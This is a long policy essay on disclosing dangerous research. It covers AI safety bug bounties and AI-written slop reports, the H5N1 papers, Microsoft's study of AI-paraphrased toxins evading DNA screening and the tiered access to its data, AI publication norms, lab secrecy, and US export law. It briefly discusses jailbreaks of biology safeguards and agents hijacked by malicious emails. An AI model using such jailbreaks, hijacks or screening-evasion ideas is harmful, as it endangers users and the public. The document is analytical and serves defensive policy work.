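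Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has fixed the flaw. With ordinary software, any competent person can install the new version after an advisory and try the old attack. OpenAI's biology agreement requires testers to keep every prompt, answer, finding and message confidential, and its published terms give no end date. If a tester defeated GPT-5's safeguards in September 2025 and the same prompt still worked months later, she could tell OpenAI but not the public. Other developers would not know to test their own models for the same weakness.

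Companies could help outsiders judge their safeguards without publishing any attack technique. Anthropic's counts of participants, hours and successes already give outsiders a rough idea of how hard its safeguards are to break. A company could also report how long each repair took and whether the original attack failed afterwards. It could let an independent body such as AISI repeat the attack under the same secrecy rules. Readers would still have to trust that body, but it would have less reason than the developer to call a weak repair a success.

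### Two assessments of safety bounties

Patrick Levermore examined these trade-offs for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in the first half of 2023. He interviewed staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and the bounty platform HackerOne, among others, and concluded that safety bounties were worth trying. He expected them to achieve less than software bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix quickly.

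The closest precedent Levermore found was OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, though the contest had turned up more examples of known problems. The researcher blamed mistakes in the contest's design and suggested asking each entrant for a set of examples of one problem. Levermore thought even unoriginal reports could help if a developer counted them, because the counts would show which attacks people found easiest.

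He worried that public testing would spread harmful knowledge. He thought this unlikely to be serious with the models of 2023, but as models improved, the testing itself might produce working scams or software that copies itself. He compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. He recommended that organisers review the danger every year and stop running bounties if it became too great. He also worried that a company that pays for private reports may silence people who would otherwise have published striking examples of AI going wrong. He thought such examples could persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously.

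In Levermore's preferred design, an independent organisation or a government, rather than the developer, would define a threshold for a dangerous capability, and anyone could try to make a publicly available model cross it. Successful entrants could earn up to $1 million, and the organisers would publish every submission they judged safe. He estimated that a trial would cost up to $500,000 and take four months. AISI's later bounty paid people to build tests of dangerous capabilities, which such a scheme would need, but did not pay the public to make models fail them.

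An outside judge has no financial reason to dismiss a valid finding, but it cannot repair the model and may face legal trouble if the developer has not agreed to the testing. Public entry also again risks spreading harmful knowledge, since unvetted people may find the worst behaviour. Levermore's second choice was a public contest judged by a company's panel of experts, and his third was private tests for trusted hunters with extra access to the model. For biology, the best arrangement may be to combine an independent judge with vetted entrants, an option he did not list.

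*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the companies' programmes as too narrow. It reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six findings since July 2025, a period that apparently began before the public launch. Its average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded about 12 flaws a month.

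The essay's preferred explanation for the low number is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. It also suggests that few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects. The essay recommends that companies publish examples of both, with reasons, and leave out details that would help an attacker. This would also save researchers from working on flaws that do not qualify.

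The essay also objects to the 50% rule because a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. The example does not quite fit, since OpenAI applies the rule to hijacked agents and excludes jailbreaks from the programme, but the objection is sound for agents too. If a malicious email hijacks an agent one time in 20, the email fails the 50% test, but an attacker who sends it to 100 people has a 99% chance of hijacking at least one agent.

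OpenAI has a practical reason to want attacks it can reproduce. If an attack works 1 time in 20, an engineer must try it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work once, and then about as many times again to be fairly confident that a repair has stopped it. But a computer can run these trials at little expense. OpenAI could ask for a measured success rate and adjust the payment to it, instead of requiring a fixed minimum rate. According to the essay, the programme's detailed rules already allow less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

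The essay also proposes ways to make bounties more open. Companies would advertise them inside their chatbots, accept more public submissions and use language models to grade the submissions. People without a record in the field could qualify for the private programmes, perhaps through a trial in a test environment with no sensitive information. More entrants would mean more reports to check, and by 2026 many sponsors could not keep up with the reports they already had.

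### Reports written by AI

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of ordinary flaws through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google had warned in March about AI-written reports of trivial or imaginary bugs (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). Google still accepts reports about attacks on the software supply chain and has promised an update in early 2027.

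Cheap reports can overwhelm a bounty. Suppose each valid report earns $1,000. Someone who spends $500 worth of time on each report loses money unless at least half are valid. If an AI agent can write one for $1, the same person breaks even when one in a thousand is valid. If staff need half an hour to reject each bad report, they spend about 500 hours to receive that one real flaw. The sender has no reason to check reports before submitting them, because the sponsor bears nearly all the cost of a bad one.

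The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026, which reduced the incentive to submit them. They had once received seven AI-generated reports within 16 hours, and their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said he wanted to "reduce the noise", according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The project later resumed accepting reports through HackerOne, without paying for them. Jackson reports in *Bug bounty isn't dead, but the old model is breaking* that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, paused submissions and that the software project Node.js dropped its bounty. Intel also suspended its bounty but has not confirmed why, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

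Other sponsors have tried to make checking easier. Under its November changes, OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports, especially those with a reliable *proof of concept*, a demonstration that triggers the flaw. Staff can run the demonstration before reading the argument, which helps them dismiss imaginary bugs quickly. But a working demonstration is also what an attacker would want most, so higher-quality reports are more dangerous if they leak.

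Google has encouraged researchers to send fixes to its Patch Rewards Program instead. That may move the burden to other reviewers. In an August 2026 test by researchers at the security company 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved. The AI did much better when it had more background information.

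Funding maintainers addresses the shortage of reviewers more directly. In March 2026, a group including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security projects, partly to handle poor reports.

AI also finds many real flaws, so better filters would not solve the whole problem. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026 and 966 in September. Linux maintainers said they were overwhelmed after AI tools helped raise the number of vulnerabilities to a record 2,000 per release. When engineers cannot fix flaws as fast as people report them, embargoes grow longer or end before there is a fix. A long embargo protects users less if attackers have similar tools and can find the same flaw in the meantime.

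Restricting a bounty to vetted people can reduce bad reports, and OpenAI's biology programme already does this for other reasons. But it would exclude capable newcomers, and independent hunters already compete with companies that have early access to the strongest models. A sponsor could instead let anyone submit reports and give priority to people whose earlier reports were valid.

### A training method in the same process

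The researcher with the ChatGPT bug knows to tell OpenAI, because only OpenAI can fix its website. The inventor of the Muon training method had no equivalent party to tell in October 2024, so coordinated disclosure would have failed at the first step. A large AI developer would have had no flaw to repair and could have used the method to train stronger models. Reporting it privately would have given that company a capability gain and delayed everyone else's.

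Triage would be slow and uncertain. An engineer can confirm the problem with the faulty web address within minutes by opening it, but researchers had to train many models to judge how much Muon mattered, and they still disagreed. No severity scale would have helped, since the method had no particular victim and its possible harm depended on what other people trained with it.

It is also unclear what a reward would buy. There would be no flaw to fix, so the buyer would be paying either to use the method or to keep it from others, and could not stop another researcher from inventing the same method a month later.

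Any end date for the embargo is arbitrary because there is no repair to wait for. A 90-day embargo on Muon would have ended in January 2025, and defenders would have been no safer unless they had spent those three months preparing for stronger models. The people best placed to prepare, such as software maintainers and companies that screen DNA orders, would have had little use for the details of an optimizer. They would have needed a forecast of which capabilities might arrive sooner, and nobody could have made one from tests of a 124-million-parameter model.

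The legal terms of a bug bounty also give a company no leverage over someone who invents a training method. A bug hunter accepts an embargo partly because she needs the company's permission to test its systems. The inventor works on their own code with rented chips, so they need nobody's permission and can publish at any time unless a contract, an employer or a law prevents it.

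## Disclosing dangerous research: the H5N1 papers and the DNA-screening study

Biologists, like the inventor of a training method, sometimes produce a result that could help malicious actors and that nobody can simply patch. They call research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends *dual-use research*. In 2011, two laboratories finished papers on a dangerous bird flu before anyone had settled who should read them, and the journals eventually published both. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the checks that companies run on DNA orders. They warned some of the companies, helped repair the checks, and then published the study without its most sensitive parts.

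### The bird-flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird-flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether that could change. Each team produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

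That autumn, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. By then, Fouchier had described his work at a conference and two magazines had reported on it, according to *H5N1*, an anonymous online timeline.

In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The recommendation was not binding, but NIH accepted it and the journals held the papers back.

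*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to remove the details if the US government created a way to give them to scientists who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. No such system existed, and whoever ran one would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, including those in countries where the virus was circulating, and trust every recipient not to pass the details on. Export law also made sharing the details harder, because it exempts published research but not details that a journal withholds.

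The World Health Organization advised full publication in February 2012. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish after further revision, as recorded in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). According to NIH, the board's members had seen revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information. They now thought the results would directly help scientists who monitor flu viruses in the wild. Kawaoka believed it also helped that he had told them the virus needed very few changes, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

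CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that the board still wanted some of the information Fouchier had given it kept out of his paper. On 20 April, the director of NIH and the US health secretary endorsed full publication, according to *The Scientist*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why the review came too late

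The experiments were over when the board first met, so it could not ask for a safer design. Editors and reviewers already had copies of the manuscripts, and Fouchier's audience knew his main result. That result alone was useful to a malicious actor with skill in virology, because it showed that the experiment could work. Removing the details would have protected only the methods, and only as long as everyone with a copy kept them secret.

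The board had no way to share the details with selected readers only, so it had to choose between releasing them to everyone and withholding them from flu scientists too. Its reversal may have been justified, because it had learned more about the benefits. But six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, and the government could offer them no workable compromise.

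The US government announced a new policy the day before the board announced its reversal. It told federal agencies to look for dual-use risks in the research they funded, so that they could intervene before a paper reached a journal.

### A weakness in the checks on DNA orders

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines the protein's shape and function. Scientists who want to make a protein usually order DNA that encodes it from a supplier such as Twist Bioscience. Many suppliers check who the customer is and run software that compares the requested DNA with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. These checks are largely voluntary. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries have agreed on common practices through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC).

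The screening software checked whether a sequence resembled known ones, but AI design tools can write a new sequence that may keep a protein's original shape. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, calls this paraphrasing. In autumn 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available tools could rewrite a toxin so that the software would miss it. Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin, entirely on a computer.

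According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, tested the variants on their software, which failed to detect them. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that the software missed up to 100% of them. The student newspaper The Tech (2025) reports that four suppliers, not two, took part in this first test, and that virtually all the potentially harmful sequences got through.

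### Warning, repair and publication

Horvitz and Wittmann dated their first report 27 October 2023 and showed it to a few trusted people, including government officials. According to The Tech, a White House biosecurity official brought the paper to the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

Horvitz then asked Microsoft's security staff how they handled unknown software flaws. On their advice, he modelled the repair on a computer emergency response team, which coordinates the response to a security problem. His team included suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists.

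The team also had to decide whom it could safely tell. It reasoned that it could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal, who worked on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, explained that there was no point in withholding information from people who could already work it out, but no reason to share it with anyone else.

The developers first updated their software to catch the ricin variants. To see whether the fix worked more generally, the team extended the test to 62 toxins, most of them under export controls, and ten viral proteins. It tested 76,080 sequences based on these 72 proteins, according to CEP's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Many variants would probably not work as toxins, so the team used computer predictions of their structure to identify those most likely to keep their function, which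 the software most needed to catch.

Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the team told IGSC members about the weakness around July 2024, when it could also tell them where to get the updated software. The first public version of the study followed in December. The final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

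Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in the December version, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that after the repair the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants judged more likely to work. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of zero, which covers only ricin variants and the first suppliers tested. The 97% covers all 72 proteins and leaves out variants that probably would not work. Before the repair, some tools flagged hardly any of the most plausible variants, while others did better.

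The repaired software still missed about 3% of the variants that mattered most, and a supplier benefits only if it installs the update. A laboratory with its own DNA-making equipment may not need a supplier. James Diggans of Twist, who also chairs the IGSC, told CEP that US policy since 2023 has encouraged equipment makers to vet their customers. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repaired tools were still effective in a harder test, in two cases after a further upgrade. It warns that better design tools will eventually defeat any software that relies on resemblance to known sequences, and that developers therefore need ways to predict what a sequence does.

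### Who can see the withheld material

Before submitting the paper to *Science*, the team asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much to reveal. Some urged full disclosure so that other researchers could check and extend the work, while others feared it would help attackers. The team left out some details and explained why, but the journal's reviewers asked for those details.

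Horvitz's group responded with *tiered access*, giving people different amounts of a result according to who they are and what they need. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the restricted material and manages access to it.

The team sorted the material by how much each item would help someone who could already use the open-source design tools. It identified three categories of concern. A list of the rewritten sequences might save a malicious actor some work, and the same list with a record of which sequences the software had caught might save considerably more. The complete code might also make misuse much easier. The team published much of the rest, including details it had left out of the December 2024 version.

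Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers can get access. They apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material they will receive, including a promise not to disclose it.

IBBIS can reclassify material when the risk subsides, but Microsoft has not given a date or numerical test for this. A sensible time would be when suppliers' software catches almost every variant on the list, since the list would then be much less useful to an attacker. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, and if IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation will take over.

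The agreement cannot stop a dishonest scientist from leaking the files, but IBBIS knows who has them. The researchers used the system again for the sensitive data from their 2026 study.

| | H5N1 papers | DNA-screening study |
|---|---|---|
| First security advice from outside | After submission to a journal | Before public release |
| People who could repair the weakness | None, beyond general preparation for a pandemic | Makers of screening software |
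| Access for selected scientists | No system existed | Applications to IBBIS |
| Time from submission or first report to journal publication | Less than a year | About two years |
| Final outcome | Full publication | Publication with some data and code restricted |

Better planning was only part of the difference. The screening team could explain the weakness and show how well the fix worked without printing the sequences. Flu scientists needed to know which genetic changes to look for, and those changes were among the most sensitive details in the H5N1 papers.

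### Publication norms in AI

The screening team varied what it released, when it released it and who received it. Proposals for AI publication norms cover many of the same choices. In a 2019 paper on the tension between openness and prudence in AI research, Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya pointed out that researchers have these options besides publishing or staying silent.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute held two public consultations in 2020 with the Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies, universities and civil-society groups. Afterwards, the institute recommended that conferences require statements on a paper's wider impact and give authors extra pages for them. It also suggested a network of peers researchers could consult about difficult publication decisions.

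In 2021, the Partnership on AI asked heads of research to consider possible harms earlier in a project and to praise people who point them out. It also recommended that conferences and journals create a separate review process for papers with serious risks. Considering harms earlier would address the main problem in the H5N1 case, but a separate review at submission could repeat it, because AI researchers often post their papers online before a conference accepts them.

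Neither organisation's main recommendations included a body like IBBIS to hold restricted material. Without one, a reviewer who thinks some details are dangerous has much the same choice as the NSABB had in 2012.

Conference rules mostly require authors to discuss risks rather than restrict access. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a mandatory impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the following year. The 2025 checklist asked authors whether they had discussed harmful uses and described safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer no or say a question did not apply. ICML, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024 but offers a standard sentence for authors who see nothing in particular to highlight.

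Under the guidance for the NeurIPS checklist, authors did not need to mention that a generic method for optimizing neural networks could help someone train a deepfake generator faster. Muon is such a method. The exemption is reasonable for most papers, because otherwise nearly every paper on training would carry the same warning. But it means the rule does not cover this kind of proliferation, even when the gain is large.

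Journals in the life sciences go further. *Nature*'s publisher asks authors to declare certain dual-use risks, and its editors can consult security experts. *Science* accepted the IBBIS arrangement for the screening study, but that does not require other authors to use a similar arrangement.

Journals and conferences can't control work that researchers never submit. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made this point at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), saying that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about formal publication and just put models and results on their own websites. Muon's inventor released it in a similar way, through code and a blog post.

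### Delay, gatekeeping and unequal access

Restrictions can delay urgent research, a problem a University of Virginia researcher considers in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Early in the pandemic, scientists measured how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter human cells and escape antibodies. A proposed system of security levels for biological data might have restricted much of that work when vaccine developers needed it.

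An access committee could reduce the delay by approving laboratories in advance and relaxing its rules during an outbreak. In the screening study, IGSC's members had the fix about 15 months before the *Science* paper appeared, so the long wait for publication did little to slow the defence, though it did delay academic scientists who might have found a better fix.

Gatekeepers may also withhold too much. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that opinions among the screening study's reviewers varied widely with how much risk each would tolerate. The most cautious had the most influence, because satisfying every reviewer could mean removing anything that any one of them objected to. If each of ten reviewers independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless detail, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A majority vote would almost never remove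 that detail, but it could overrule the only reviewer who had noticed a real danger.

More information won't always settle such disagreements because, as Diggans pointed out, nobody can responsibly make the proteins to test whether they would work as weapons. He called for a common vocabulary and clearer norms so that reviewers could at least explain why they disagreed.

EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, had less trouble. Nick Sofroniew, who represented the company at the workshop, said its reviewers agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. The company had removed millions of viral sequences from one model's training data. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks involving viruses, which made it less valuable to scientists developing vaccines. Gitter argued that developers should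 default to openness and restrict access only for a specific reason.

Tiered access can also favour scientists at well-known institutions. IBBIS asks for an affiliation, which may be a problem for independent researchers. A committee may also recognise a famous university more readily than a small laboratory in a poor country. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested involving scientists with fewer resources in designing the rules. Publishing the criteria would also help, because applicants could see what they had to prove and challenge a refusal. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, proposes criteria for identifying legitimate users.

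Jaime Yassif of NTI told the workshop that most biological AI tools are not high-risk and could stay open. For the rest, a developer can keep the tool on its own servers and give users access there. Yassif said governments would have to help because independent academics and small startups could not pay for this. Microsoft's endowment covered the cost for its own study, but few researchers have a sponsor that large.

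### What a training method could borrow

The screening team's way of sorting its material would work well for a training method. When Moonshot AI adapted Muon for larger models, a reviewer could have asked how much each item the company planned to publish would help a malicious actor. The two corrections to Muon took only a few lines to describe, while the code for running it on large clusters would have saved another team more engineering work.

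Withholding an idea is harder than withholding a dataset. Microsoft could announce that many rewritten toxins had escaped detection while keeping the sequences private. But if an inventor had announced that equalizing the strengths in a momentum matrix saved computation, a competent reader could have rebuilt Muon from that sentence. The inventor could have announced only the saving and let an independent laboratory confirm it under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone would then have known that such a gain was possible but would have had to find the method themselves.

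Deciding who should have access would also be difficult. IBBIS can look for scientists whose work requires toxin data, but almost everyone who trains models has a legitimate use for a better training method. Many would use it to train open-weight models, and the public would then get the benefit even if nobody revealed the method. An access agreement would therefore have to cover the models as well as the method, and many developers would refuse to sign it.

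IBBIS reclassifies material when the risk subsides, and an embargo on a training method could end in a similar way. A custodian could release the method as soon as someone else published one that worked about as well. Continued secrecy would then protect very little and would deny the inventor credit. The custodian would have to follow the field closely and might find it difficult to compare the two methods, as happened when tests of Muon gave conflicting results.

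Private warnings become useful again once someone has used the method to train a model and tested what the model can do. If it can redesign toxins or find software flaws, its developer can warn DNA suppliers or software maintainers without revealing the training method. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a co-author of the screening study, wants to set up channels for AI developers to give such warnings before publication. Developers would have to run the tests before releasing the model, since the people they warned would need time to respond.

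## Laboratory secrecy and export law

No organization like IBBIS controls access to training methods, so a laboratory that finds a better method decides for itself who will see it. It can keep the method as a trade secret, show it only to staff who need it, or delay the paper. United States export law can restrict privately sharing code with some people abroad, but it exempts most code that the owner makes public.

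### Trade secrets and delayed papers

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It lasts until other people learn it, whereas a patent usually expires after 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the invention. The owner of a trade secret can sue an employee who takes it to a rival, but cannot stop a rival from discovering the same method independently. AI agents are making such discovery easier for routine improvements.

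Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. In 2025, a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) includes the remark and the newspaper's description of new rules under which "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The Financial Times report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

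The reported motives were mainly commercial. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* (Sherwood News) cites former researchers who said the company had also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Nolan's article, from August 2026, describes the 2025 rules and mentions no later change.

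Delaying publication of a training method slows its spread, whatever the motive. But a rule based on commercial value will often delay the wrong papers if the goal is to prevent misuse. It delays profitable methods that pose little danger and may allow publication of dangerous results that no competitor would pay for. It can also hide information that makes people safer, such as evidence that a product fails. A short delay might be justified for a paper about OpenAI's weaknesses so that OpenAI can fix them, but coordinated disclosure can provide that delay without a general embargo.

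### How secrets escape

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day of that move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures Nolan cites from Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI staff using public information.

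Former laboratory employees can reveal secrets without taking any files. They know which approaches worked and which failed, and may not realise how much of that the laboratory considers secret.

The more people who know a method, the more likely it is that at least one will leave for a rival during an embargo. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of leaving for a rival in any year, independently of the others. If 50 people know the method, the chance that at least one leaves during a six-month embargo is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. If only 10 people know it, the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. These inputs are illustrative, and many people who leave will keep their former employer's secrets.

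In 2025, US prosecutors charged a Chinese national who had worked for a large American technology company, alleging that this person uploaded the company's confidential technical information and left to start a technology company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes the case.

Someone who stole a model's weights would have a working model immediately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025, although intruders had broken into Microsoft's email systems. A company might not notice a theft, or might choose not to announce it.

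In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Stanford researchers did this openly in 2023, when they built Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The examples cost less than $500 to generate. OpenAI and Anthropic have since accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. Keeping a training method secret doesn't prevent distillation, because a distiller can copy some of a model's skills without knowing how it was trained. The developer has to detect and block the accounts that collect the outputs.

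Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that several other factors matter at least as much. These include break-ins and insiders, as well as innovation by Chinese scientists, which American secrecy would not prevent.

### What it would take to protect a method

Methods are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, and the files are so large that copying them takes time. A method is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a thief may need only a few sentences of it. Experts told RAND that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Some ideas also leak through the product. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before answering, its rivals know that the approach works.

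Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to steal a method. The experts worried most about human contact, including casual talk at conferences. They thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords or a talkative former employee. The report then describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger opponent:

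| Level | Opponent | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with $1,000 and several days | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | One professional with $10,000 and several weeks | Sharing only with teams that need the method, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
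| 4 | A state operation with 100 people and $10 million | Isolated networks, limits on travel, review of staff publications |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion | No remote work, no staff shared between the most secret compartments, housing on site |

Compartments are the main defence from level 3 upwards. Each group of researchers sees only part of the company's methods, so a spy or a departing employee can reveal only that part. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may also breach the compartments by suggesting a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to see it.

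The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has tested whether a laboratory at level 4 would stop a state operation. The experts agreed on basic precautions but disagreed about whether the strictest ones were worth the damage to research. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call the field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped". They say this in passing while discussing the filters developers use to clean training data, so it is an informed opinion, not a survey finding. It is consistent with the RAND team's claim to have produced the first systematic plan for protecting such secrets.

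Few misusers could afford to train a large model from scratch with a stolen method, although they could sell the method to someone who could. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to methods applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds. A small team can afford to use these on an open-weight model. A laboratory mainly concerned about misuse might therefore guard a strong scaffold more closely than an optimizer, even if the optimizer is worth more to its competitors.

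### What US export law leaves free

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and *technology*, which here means technical information such as designs and know-how. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to all items in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere, with some exclusions. Whether a covered item needs an export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

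eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from the export regulations once the owner makes them available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting them on a public website.

Suppose a contest sponsor in California has code that halves the cost of training a model, and posts it in a public repository under a licence that lets anyone copy it. The code now counts as published, so the export regulations no longer apply to it. An engineer at a company on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations, can download it the same day.

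If the sponsor had instead emailed the same file to that engineer as a contestant and asked for it to stay private, the file would be unpublished US software, and sending it abroad would be an export. Ordinary training code is probably not on the department's list of specially controlled items, so the sponsor could usually send it to a contestant in France or Japan without a licence. But many entries on the Entity List require a licence for anything the regulations cover. The sponsor could therefore need a licence to send the file privately to that engineer, even though publishing it for everyone would not require one.

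The exclusion of published material from export controls makes some sense, because a licence works by controlling who receives an item and achieves nothing when the recipient can already download it. The exclusion also lets scientists publish without asking the government first. Its weakness is that it applies even when the publication itself gave foreign readers access.

Publishing is therefore legally easier for a contest sponsor. A sponsor that shares code only among contestants has to check where they live and whom they work for. This may apply even to contestants in the United States, because showing controlled source code to a foreign national there can count as an export. Requiring every entry to be published, as OpenAI did in Parameter Golf, avoids these checks for the code, although sanctions may still prevent the sponsor from paying some winners. A private contest among vetted teams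 would do more to prevent misuse but would involve more legal work.

The law allows an author to privately send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or journal reviewer before publication, if the author intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. A sponsor that plans to keep the code secret cannot rely on this provision.

A second exclusion covers *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A university team can therefore discuss unfinished training code with a foreign colleague. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly checks the paper for patentable inventions or its own confidential information. But if the team lets the sponsor block publication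 because of possible misuse, it may lose the exclusion, and its foreign members may need licences to continue working. This discourages universities from agreeing in advance to the kind of security review that came too late for the H5N1 papers.

### The withdrawn rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also introduced the first US export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

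The controls did not cover open-weight models, because their weights are published. They also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since foreign users could already download the more powerful model. A developer could therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them.

BIS could have controlled open weights even though they are published. Its rules generally exclude published material, but they already cover some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, even when these are posted online. Like those files, a model's weights are ready to use. But a control on open weights would have affected many harmless users and could not have recalled copies already abroad.

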